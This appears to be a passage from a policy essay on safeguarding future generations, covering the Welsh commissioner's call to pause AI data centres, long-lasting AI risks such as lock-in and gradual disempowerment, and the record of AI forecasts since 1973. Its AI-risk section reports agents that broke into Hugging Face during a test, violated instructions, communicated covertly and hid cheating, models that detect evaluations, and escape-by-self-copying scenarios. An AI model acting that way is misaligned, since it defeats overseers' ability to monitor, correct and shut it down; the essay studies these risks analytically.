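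These findings deserve more weight than the commissioner's own figures because the auditor does not need the Act to look successful. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Year of Impact, Powering Change* (2026) reports a 38 per cent rise in public bodies accredited for paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary minimum. Walker had told the Senedd that 13 bodies were accredited at the start, so the rise amounts to about five, and it mainly benefits people alive today. Every local public services board is now assessing the risks of climate change, compared with half before. This is more relevant to later generations, though an assessment is only a first step.

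Critics argue that public bodies can satisfy the Act on paper. The Labour politician Mick Antoniw warned that it could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. Several organisations told the Senedd committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, and that attempts to stop fast-food outlets had failed. A seaweed farm may be an exception. It relied on the Act when it successfully appealed against a short-term licence, according to Stephen Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* (2026).

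The legal difficulty is that the Act's duties concern procedure. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the committee that courts could probably enforce some of the Act through judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body acted lawfully. A judge could ask whether a council had taken the long term into account, but not whether it had made the best choice for people born in 2070. If a US regulator had the same duty and shortened the 90-day wait, it could win in court by showing that it had considered later generations and decided against them.

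Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, called the absence of enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice". Some health and environmental officials also preferred the existing approach. They warned that stricter enforcement could replace collaboration with a focus on compliance and have unintended consequences. The witnesses were fairly evenly divided. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. Howe wanted a narrower power to go to court only when a body failed to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review.

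### The pause on AI data centres

The commissioner's strategy named AI and food for special attention. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives each its own chapter, but food has received more of the office's effort. At a February 2026 hearing of the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026), Heledd Morgan, one of Walker's directors, said this was because the office had limited capacity, public bodies were keen to work on food, and other organisations were already working on AI.

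Walker's team had therefore concentrated on bringing those organisations together. It advised a government group on AI and helped with a training course that presents AI to public servants in terms of the Act. Morgan also said that the government had met the office's recommendation for a dedicated AI resource by creating an Office for Artificial Intelligence, although it might have done so without being asked. The government did not accept a second proposal, for a commission on AI's effects on public services, the workforce and digital infrastructure. The Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026) marks the proposal "not applicable", on the grounds that an advisory group and ethical guidelines already existed.

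Walker went further in November 2026, demanding that ministers pause approvals of new AI data centres until clear national guidance was in place. Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* reports that developers had proposed five large sites with a combined capacity of more than 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 154 megawatts operating in Wales in 2024. One planned growth zone alone could need electricity equal to about 13 per cent of the country's 2024 generating capacity.

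Stephen Price reported in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker had warned about the data centres' demand for energy and water, and their consequences for the climate, the environment and nearby communities. Walker wanted public assessments of the effects on land, wildlife and equality, and of the combined effect of all the sites. He also wanted the economic benefits shared more widely.

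All these effects come from the data centres themselves. In his call, Walker did not mention what the AI systems running inside them might do, such as replace workers outside the data centre industry, concentrate power or escape human control. He accepted that Wales "cannot determine the global direction of AI". His focus is reasonable, since Welsh ministers control planning permission but have little say over how companies in California train their models. But it means that the official with the clearest duty to speak for later generations has not used this campaign to address the AI risks that could matter most to them.

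Carbon dioxide is the effect on Walker's list most certain to reach people born much later. A data centre stops using water when it closes, although the power stations and grid lines built for it may remain. But a pause would not necessarily reduce emissions, and could raise them if a developer moved the same project to a country with dirtier electricity. Walker's case is stronger for effects that stay in Wales, such as damage to a river or habitat.

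His office also commissioned a Beaufort Research poll, which found that 66 per cent of people in Wales were concerned about how AI data centres would affect water, energy and other natural resources (29 per cent "very" and 37 per cent "fairly"). This is not evidence of support for a pause, because someone can be fairly concerned about water and still want the investment. The teenagers who spoke in support of the campaign will live with the results for longer than the ministers will, but they were not a substitute for future generations.

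The Welsh Government neither accepted nor rejected the pause. It promised an update on its planning policy for data centres before the end of 2026, and said that existing planning and environmental rules ensured proper checks. Ministers had shown some caution before Walker spoke by taking over the decision on a large data centre in Cardiff on 11 November, as Shipton (2026) reported in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff ‘called in’ by Welsh Government*. But on 2 December the enterprise minister, Adam Price, announced talks with an investor about another data centre, on a former coal mine at Nant Helen. By then the countryside charity CPRW had backed the commissioner, as Shipton reported in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*. Walker can draw attention to such a demand, but he has no power to impose the pause.

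### The United Nations and the European Union

On 22 September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside the wider Pact for the Future. The declaration commits governments to take later generations into account and to make more use of foresight. It is not legally binding, and its first full review is due in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. The declaration covers new technologies in general terms, while the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same day, makes specific commitments on AI and calls for an international scientific panel on it.

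The declaration also took note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations. Reports for the tenth anniversary of the Welsh commissioner's post disagree about whether the UN has created the envoy role. Stephen Price wrote that the UN had "proposed" an envoy, whereas Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* said that the UN had "created" one. Neither report names an envoy, so they do not establish that the UN has appointed one.

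The European Union has no independent guardian for future generations. Since December 2024, European Commissioner Glenn Micallef has been responsible for "intergenerational fairness", along with youth, culture and sport. His tasks include preparing a strategy on intergenerational fairness. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, wrote in April that the subject was rising on the EU's agenda. None of this creates a duty that a court could enforce. The EU's binding rules on AI are in a separate law, the AI Act of 2024, which regulators apply without any special representative for future generations.

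### Can such bodies survive when they matter?

A common objection to these bodies is that future generations most need an advocate when a government is determined to ignore them, and that government usually has the votes to abolish the advocate. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, two academics who gave evidence to the Senedd committee, cited Israel as a warning because, in their view, the commissioner's considerable powers led to the end of the post after a single term. On this argument, the Welsh commissioner and the Finnish committee have survived because neither can stop a government from doing what it wants.

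The pattern fits, but it rests on only four cases. If two of the four had lost their status at random, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two with the strongest powers. Hungary's commissioner lost his separate office in a reorganisation that also affected other specialist commissioners, so the government may not have been reacting to his work on future generations in particular.

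Defenders of the Welsh model reply that advice can achieve something without provoking abolition. Howe, Jane Davidson (the former minister who first promoted the Act) and the auditor general all told the committee that they would rather change how officials think than punish them. But the auditor general also found that system-wide change has not happened, which weakens this reply.

The effects of a body that speaks for future generations can outlast it. Hungary's 2012 constitution, which came with the demotion of the commissioner for future generations to deputy ombudsman, obliges the state to preserve natural resources for future generations. Such a duty is harder to remove quietly than a single official because several people can invoke it. In 2018 the president, not the deputy ombudsman, brought the case in which the Constitutional Court relied on that duty to strike down a law that would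 have let people drill many wells without a permit.

Some people would say that a parliament should be able to abolish a guardian. Future generations cannot dismiss a commissioner who misjudges their interests, and an official whom no one could remove would be hard to correct. Parliaments can still make it harder for ministers to punish an inconvenient guardian. The Senedd committee proposed that the Senedd, instead of the government, should appoint and fund the next Welsh commissioner. The Senedd could still repeal the Act, but only by a public vote, whereas a minister can now weaken the office by giving it too little money for a review.

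## Effects of advanced AI that could last for generations

The Welsh commissioner's campaign dealt with data centres, but most claims about AI and future generations concern the AI systems themselves. The claims differ in how the harm or benefit would arise and what would make it last.

### Extinction and permanent loss of control

The most extreme claim is that AI could kill everyone or take control away from people for good. Somebody might use an AI system to design a biological weapon. Or a system might pursue goals its developers never intended, hide this, and then act too suddenly for anyone to stop it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most research on AI's existential risks deals with these two dangers.

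Human extinction would be permanent, and a loss of control over AI systems would last if they could prevent people from shutting them down, for instance by copying themselves to computers around the world. Developers face a milder version of this problem when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to help people make weapons.

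Testers can already check for parts of this danger, such as a model trying to copy itself, evade monitoring or resist being shut down. But some models can now detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, concluded in 2026 that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of good behaviour, because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

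In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, says that the agents violated instructions, communicated covertly and covered up their cheating, but that there is little evidence they acted of their own volition. The article claims no special knowledge of AI, but draws on long experience of environmental warnings, and advises examining each step between a capability and a catastrophe. That is sound advice, but volition may not be an essential step, because agents that nobody could stop would be dangerous whether or not they wanted anything. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after tracing the attack to them, so the incident is evidence of serious unauthorised behaviour but not of a lasting loss of control.

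A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate the risk. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call probabilities of existential risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy. The wide disagreement among participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration supports their view. This disagreement is a good reason not to base a law on any one estimate, but it does not show that the risk is small.

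### How AI could make institutions last

Institutions usually change or collapse because people forget, disobey, die, rebel or lose wars. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The paper focuses on what AGI would make feasible and only briefly discusses how likely that is.

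It begins with memory. A constitution records only a little of what its founders thought, so later judges have to guess how it applies to things the founders never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a system that understood the founders' aims in detail, and consult it. Digital copies also need not decay. Suppose each copy of a single digit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1 per cent chance of an error each year, and a computer compares the copies every year and restores the version that most of them contain. With three independent copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

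3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,400. With five copies it is about one in 100,000. The copies would have to be in different places, because one earthquake could destroy a whole data centre.

Somebody also has to carry out the founders' aims, but officials and soldiers have aims of their own, such as status or survival. AI systems might be more dependable, because designers could test them in many simulated crises and perhaps read their reasoning directly. This assumes that people can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, which is called the alignment problem and hasn't been solved yet. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if people kept building more capable systems without solving it, the systems could end up in charge.

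A loyal system might still change as it learned. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, or consult an untouched copy of the original before major decisions. It could also have many systems with different experiences vote, so that random changes cancelled out. A very cautious institution might ban new philosophy or technology that could raise questions its founders had not settled.

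An institution that used advanced AI and had no serious rival might last for millions of years. Human leaders die, and their successors may want different things, but AI systems need not age. Coups succeed when soldiers join or tolerate them, and loyal machines would do neither. Institutions also face threats from foreign armies, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and from technologies that help their rivals, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution without serious rivals could survive these threats too, because it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons or a competing power.

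An institution would need to last only a century or two to affect people born in 2100, but even that requires removing nearly every cause of collapse. Suppose an institution faces four independent dangers, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending it in any given year. By the persistence formula, it has about a 2 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI removed three of the dangers, the chance would still be only 37 per cent. Finnveden and his co-authors cite a similar result from Anders Sandberg, who found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

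It is also unclear how any institution would become so powerful. The claim about millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create such an institution. Holden Karnofsky has used lock-in to argue that this century may be the most important in history, but his *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

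Lock-in could also develop gradually, if a government secured its position for a few decades and then kept extending that period, so there might be no single moment when people realised what was happening. Early signs would include armies or police forces that could operate without human cooperation, and treaties enforced by AI systems that the signatories could not overrule. Some people would welcome certain kinds of lock-in, such as a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

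### Losing influence without a disaster

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without anybody planning it, as companies and governments gradually stop needing them. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and most customers have money because they work too. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, and that share has been stable for over a century. If AI did most work more cheaply than people, they would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

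Handing work and decisions over to AI would be hard to reverse. A company that insisted on human decisions might lose to competitors that did not. Young people would have less reason to train for work that AI was about to take over, so fewer people could do that work if a country later decided to return it to humans. Companies that gained from the change could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

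People might not notice their share of the economy shrinking, because they could still be getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 12 per cent, total wages would double. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford basic necessities.

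Labour's share of income is therefore a useful but rough early sign. It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and people can keep political power without earning wages, as pensioners do when politicians compete for their votes. On Kulveit's account, this example may be less reassuring than it seems, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people who are losing influence to organise and resist, which could slow or reverse the process. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by leading enough customers to withdraw their money. He calls this a "social singularity".

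Events in 2026 support part of this objection. Members of Congress drafted bills and the Welsh commissioner demanded a pause before the largest feared harms had occurred. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička does not estimate how strong it would have to be to succeed. Success could also depend on timing, because strikes work only while employers still need the workers.

### A small group with AI help

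A small group might also use AI to take power deliberately. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI did these jobs, a president, general or company head could seize power with far fewer helpers. The same AI systems could then help the group keep power.

In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball describes a 2026 dispute over limits on uses of this kind. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, barred the military from using the company's Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. The department decided that the contract's restrictions were too onerous, and Anthropic largely refused to give up these two. The department then dropped the company as a contractor and declared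 Claude a supply-chain risk. A company's terms of use are a weak safeguard if a government can punish the company and buy from a competitor, though none of this is evidence that anybody was planning to seize power.

AI companies could also become too powerful. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, opposes letting them police themselves. She points out that product liability, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to them, and suggests that Congress consider breaking up the largest. These remedies could prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but they would be of little use against a group that could ignore the courts.

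The main reason to doubt that a small group could use AI to secure power for generations is that its rivals would have AI too. In mid-2026, models with published weights were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. A lead of that size might not last long enough unless the group also controlled most of the computing capacity or used AI to improve its own models much faster than anyone else. Regulators could monitor how far apart developers are and whether machines are replacing the people who could block an illegal order.

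### Benefits, and effects that build up slowly

AI could also make later generations healthier and richer. A cure can last because doctors everywhere can copy it. But if AI found a cure in 2035 that researchers would otherwise have found by 2050, people who fell ill in 2060 would be no better off. Wealth can last because people invest it. If AI added a percentage point to economic growth each year for ten years, incomes would end up about 10 per cent higher, and they would stay higher unless the economy would eventually have caught up without AI.

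Narayanan and Kapoor have also raised the possibility that AI could slow scientific progress even while increasing the amount of research produced. The number of papers is therefore a poor early sign of progress. Treatments that pass clinical trials and results that other laboratories can reproduce would be better signs.

Carbon dioxide emissions are the easiest long-run effect to predict, and engineers can measure those from the power stations that supply data centres. The net effect is less certain, because AI might help reduce emissions elsewhere. The power stations may also outlast the data centres because of what Collingridge called entrenchment.

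Effects on children's upbringing are much harder to judge. Children who let AI do their schoolwork, or who spend time with an AI companion instead of friends, may grow up without skills that they would otherwise have passed on to their own children. Researchers could follow children with different habits for many years. But families choose those habits, so other differences between them could explain the results, and the technology would have changed by the time the children were adults. Schools could also teach a neglected skill again. People have misjudged new media before. Promoters once promised that radio would bring perpetual peace and television would end war, according to *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* in The Indian Express.

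### The case for slow and correctable change

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumptions behind many of these claims. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but slowly. They expect people to remain in control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

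Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, each of which has its own speed limits. Before a hospital can treat patients with a new model, for example, somebody has to build a medical product, regulators have to approve it, and doctors have to change how they work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says there are so many of these bottlenecks that AI will take decades to transform the economy. He and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time controlling AI systems as this happens.

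They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because its main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and invest in resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Data from late 2025 and early 2026 fit this view. In a large National Bureau of Economic Research survey reported by the Indian Express, 80 per cent of firms said AI was having no impact on their productivity or employment. In a Gallup survey, 38 per cent of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as three months earlier. Even Sam Altman called the uptake "surprisingly slow". In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor cited two case studies as early evidence that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

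This evidence does not rule out rapid change later, because a new technology can spread slowly at first and then quickly. One quarter of flat adoption is not enough to tell which stage it has reached. Revenues from frontier models grew more than fivefold in the year to mid-2026, so at least some customers were using them much more.

Misuse can also spread faster than ordinary adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. On misuse, they instead argue that defenders can benefit from AI too and that society can become more resilient. They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal. Thompson agrees that the economic effects will be slow, but thinks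 that dangers unknown even to developers justify restrictions on what companies can release. In 2026, new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. That supports Thompson on speed, but it does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, because defenders can use the same discoveries to repair the software.

Recursive self-improvement could be another exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework is correct "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He takes the possibility seriously, but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The proposed 90-day wait addresses this exception, so a legislator could accept most of Narayanan's argument and still support the wait as a precaution.

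Slow change can be hard to correct, as the history of leaded petrol shows. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if AI is adopted slowly, so evidence of slow adoption counts much more against a sudden takeover than against their claim. A better test of their claim would be whether legislatures can end a harmful use of AI after companies come to depend on it.

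Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They do not try to predict what would follow it, which they compare to the futility of trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their argument therefore covers the next few decades better than the lives of people born in 2100. Their essay also presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. In *Refusing “Normal Technology”*, a November talk about education, Watters (2026) drew attention to the rhetorical force of calling AI normal. Even if the description of today's AI is accurate, the prediction needs separate evidence.

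### What researchers can test

Existing methods can test some part of every claim:

| Possible effect | What would make it last | What researchers can test now |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Nobody left, or able, to reverse it | Whether models copy themselves, evade monitoring or resist shutdown |
| Lock-in of institutions or values | Exact copies, loyal AI systems and no rivals | Whether an AI system's goals stay the same during long tasks |
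| Gradual loss of influence | Competition, lost skills and weaker bargaining power | Labour's share of income, and which decisions people still make |
| Seizure of power | Forces that do not refuse orders | The gap between developers, and AI's role in armies and police |
| Cures, discoveries and wealth | Knowledge people can copy and money they can invest | Results of clinical trials, and economic growth |
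| Emissions and infrastructure | Slow natural processes and long-lived equipment | Emissions, and the planned life of power stations |
| Upbringing of children | Skills and habits that parents do not pass on | Differences between children followed over many years |

Except for emissions, it is much harder to test whether these effects would last. If a model copied itself in a laboratory, testers would still not know whether people could find and delete copies outside the laboratory. If a system kept the same goals for a month, that would be little evidence that it would keep them for a century. Forecasters could help by answering dated questions, such as whether labour will receive less than half of US national income in 2035, but their answers would cover only the early stages of these effects.

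In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They acknowledged that AI's effects on society are too diffuse for anyone to describe with high confidence, and they considered assessing loss-of-control risks to be more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. In their view, current AI systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, although evidence of the relevant abilities was growing.

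The group recommended more field tests, more analysis of how people use AI, and structured methods of risk analysis like those in nuclear safety, which few AI assessors have adopted. Usage data can provide an early warning. On a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, for example, discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. But an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, and data from users provide little information about how it affects them.

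## Predictions about AI since 1973

Claims about how long AI's effects would last are hard to test. But people have been predicting what AI will do, and when, for more than 50 years, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### A Delphi study and its 21 products

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) combined a Delphi survey with a technology assessment. The four researchers, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, thought machines were still far from human intelligence. They listed products that AI research might lead to and asked experts when each would appear, what people would use it for, and whether the consequences were likely and desirable.

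An article in IEEE Spectrum described the study again the following year (1974). Forty-one AI experts considered 21 products over three rounds, which took each of them about five hours. In a separate workshop, engineers acted as consultants to an imaginary AI company. They expected many of the products to be available within 15 years, including one that would join a machine to an animal's brain and eyes.

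| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Police computers matched fingerprints in the 1980s. Face recognition neared human accuracy around 2014 |
| Factory robot that can see | About 1980 | Carmakers used simple versions in the early 1980s |
| Automatic medical diagnosis | About 1980 | Experimental programs existed in the 1970s. US regulators first authorised one that works without a specialist in 2018 |
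| Machine that can learn any game | By 1980 | In 2017 one program learned chess, Go and shogi from their rules |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | Programs for narrow subjects appeared in the 1980s, and general ones in 2023 |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Mid-1980s | Software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997 |

The word "prototype" is vague enough that judges could disagree about whether automatic diagnosis arrived early. By the late 1970s, a Stanford program called MYCIN could recommend treatments for blood infections about as well as specialists. A lenient judge might count that, but a strict one would object that doctors never used MYCIN on patients. The forecast for the voice typewriter is easier to score, because the machine had to keep up with normal speech and make no more errors than a human typist. The 1997 software did not meet that standard. Researchers at Microsoft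 first claimed human accuracy on telephone conversations in 2016, about 30 years after the forecast date.

The expected social effects depended less on the products than the researchers assumed. They thought the typewriter might displace secretaries or change their work. Secretarial work did change, but largely because managers began typing for themselves on personal computers. The researchers also thought a machine that took spoken orders would alter shopping habits and perhaps the character of shops, but websites did that instead. The equation for long-run effects misses such cases because it includes an effect only if the technology in question arrives.

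Some of the broader concerns in the study are familiar in 2026. Machines that offered conversation and companionship might reduce contact between people, governments might use automatic identification to monitor individuals, and fewer people might make the important decisions. The researchers suggested a review board, like those in medicine, to set safety standards and recommend laws. They noted that builders design for a century of use, and argued that intelligent machines could have effects that last as long.

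None of these concerns came with a date or a probability, so nobody can score them as forecasts. They would still have given a legislator in 1974 a good list of things to watch. The dated predictions would have been less useful, because a government that retrained secretaries for the typewriter predicted for the mid-1980s would have prepared for the wrong machine.

The researchers recognised some of the study's weaknesses. Several experts disliked the questionnaire and answered half-heartedly. Real authorities tended to rate their expertise modestly, while novices overrated theirs. As a result, most people ended up as "moderately expert" and the best-informed answers got too little weight. The researchers also warned that people overestimate what technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do later.

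Some researchers in the field were more cautious. In another survey published in 1973, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 63 researchers when computers would reach human level, and most chose 50 years or longer. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that these researchers were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys. Muehlhauser found hype before 1973 but thought that later writers had exaggerated it.

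### Stanford's hundred-year study

Most forecasters never return to their predictions, but Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has a new panel answer the same questions every five years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covered what AI might do in a typical North American city.

The 2016 panel expected self-driving vehicles to become common soon, and cited a forecast that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but nearly all cars still need a driver. Like the Office of Technology Assessment in 1985, the panel was least cautious when repeating someone else's number. It also expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work once cars drove themselves, but too few cars do so to test this.

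The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The narrower claim about such machines may still be right, since nobody has shown that they exist. The general reassurance now looks less accurate, because the 2026 panel wrote that risks once seen as "pure science fiction" were emerging (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

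A 2021 report came between these two, and its panel doubted that AI would develop common-sense reasoning. ChatGPT appeared 14 months later. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news report, considers the prediction refuted. Whether it was depends on the test, since language models still make mistakes that few people would, but they can answer many everyday questions that earlier programs could not.

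The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Its 12 panel members warned that it "will be out of date by the time you read it", as Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). They also wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be by now. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the panel, went further and said that nobody had foreseen the success of large language models. The panel's "few" is more accurate, because some researchers were arguing by 2020 that models would keep improving as they got larger.

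In the new report, the panel expects the next advances in AI to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason, a prediction that the 2031 panel can check. For five years, developers have improved AI mainly by using more data and computing power, but the panel thinks that high-quality data is running short and that computing has become too expensive. The panel also warns that the next five years will surprise people just as much if the current pace continues, which is reasonable but which a later panel could not easily prove wrong.

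### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

The best-known forecast about AI and work, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to find which features went with a "yes", such as little need for originality or persuasion, and to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above 70 per cent counted as high risk.

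"The Future of Employment", published by Frey and Osborne in 2013, estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. More Americans were in work in 2023 than in 2013. This does not refute the paper, which estimated what computers could do and expressly did not predict how many jobs would disappear, a distinction many readers missed. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. A 2016 study for the OECD, which looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, put only 9 per cent of US jobs at high risk.

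"The Future of Employment" (2013) put the chance that software application developers could be replaced by computers at 4 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for customer service representatives and 94 per cent for accountants. Yet programming is one of the first occupations in which the effects of AI on employment may be visible.

Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does some of the work, such as programming and customer service. In June 2026 their employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports that employment of software developers in this age group had fallen by almost 20 per cent, but that overall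 employment data did not yet show large losses. The similarity between the two percentages is a coincidence, because the first is a gap between groups and the second is a fall over time.

AI may not have caused all of this. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers. Comparing people of the same age accounts for a weak job market for young workers in general, but not for a slump in one industry. A 2026 study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in the exposed occupations but no rise in unemployment, and a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how AI's effect on jobs is judged, but the Danish result is consistent with its findings.

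The Infobae reporter raises a concern that bears more directly on later generations. Beginners learn judgement by doing simple work. If AI does that work, companies may have nobody in 20 years to replace the retiring workers who trained without it. None of the employment figures can confirm this yet. An earlier sign would be firms hiring fewer beginners and not finding other ways to train them.

### When researchers expect machines to match people

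In repeated large surveys, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences have estimated when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work. About 740 researchers took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

In 2022 the surveys' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). The surveys also asked about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The forecast date for this moved from 2164 to 2116.

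These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human authors revised and checked it.) More likely, the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a judge and think of everything that might be difficult, while "task" does not.

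The organisers asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such smaller differences in wording can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A legislator should therefore not treat 2047 as a date that the profession has calculated.

The *change* in the answers is better evidence. The organisers used the same definitions in both years, so wording cannot easily explain why both dates moved earlier. Researchers had apparently become more impressed by AI in the year when ChatGPT spread, though not necessarily more accurate.

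Their shorter-range forecasts can be checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predictions from the 2016 edition of the survey with events:

| Milestone | Researchers expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Not when the table appeared |
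| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not when the table appeared |

AI progress on language and code came earlier than predicted, while progress on laundry came later. The 1973 study erred in the opposite way. Robots with simple vision appeared roughly on time, but machines that understood speech took decades longer than expected. No single correction, such as adding ten years to AI researchers' predictions, would have improved both sets of forecasts.

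### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of experts and superforecasters called LEAP, which answers new questions about AI every few months. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its April and May 2026 survey. The median participant saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

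LEAP's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. But the definition may not be the only reason for the late dates. The institute has acknowledged that recent results on standard tests suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which was also the error in its persuasion tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters in that tournament gave even odds of advanced AI by 2060.

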